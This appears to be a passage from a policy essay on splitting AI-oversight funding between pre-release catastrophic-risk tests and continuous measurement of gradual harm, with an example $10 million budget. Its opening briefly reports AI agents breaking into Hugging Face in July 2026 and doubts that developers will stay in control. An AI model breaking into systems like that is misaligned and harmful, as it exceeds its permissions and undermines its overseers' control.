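The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time there is, because it expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and doubts that safeguards designed for today's systems would then hold. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to assume that developers will stay in control. It is also a reason to spend on resilience, since better defences at the platform would have helped regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

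Expected harm can't settle this dispute, because the answer depends so heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. It is safer to guarantee each kind of work a minimum. An overseer with $10 million a year might divide it like this:

- $2 million for work that serves both purposes, such as access to company records, secure storage and skilled investigators
- $3 million for tests of catastrophic risks before each major release
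- $3 million for continuous measurement of gradual harm
- $2 million to move each year to whichever study is most likely to change a decision

The two minimums protect against different mistakes. If an AI model is released without a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, the mistake could be impossible to correct. A user survey that stops for two years can resume, but nobody can measure afterward what happened in between.

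How money is split between catastrophic risks and gradual harm should depend on who is spending it. A company training the most capable models should put well over half into catastrophic risks, because it can stop a dangerous release and outsiders usually can't. A consumer regulator that oversees companion apps should spend nearly everything on gradual harm. Uncommitted money should go to studies whose results could change what somebody does. If a developer would release its model whatever a test found, the overseer should first obtain the power to stop the release, or spend the money elsewhere.
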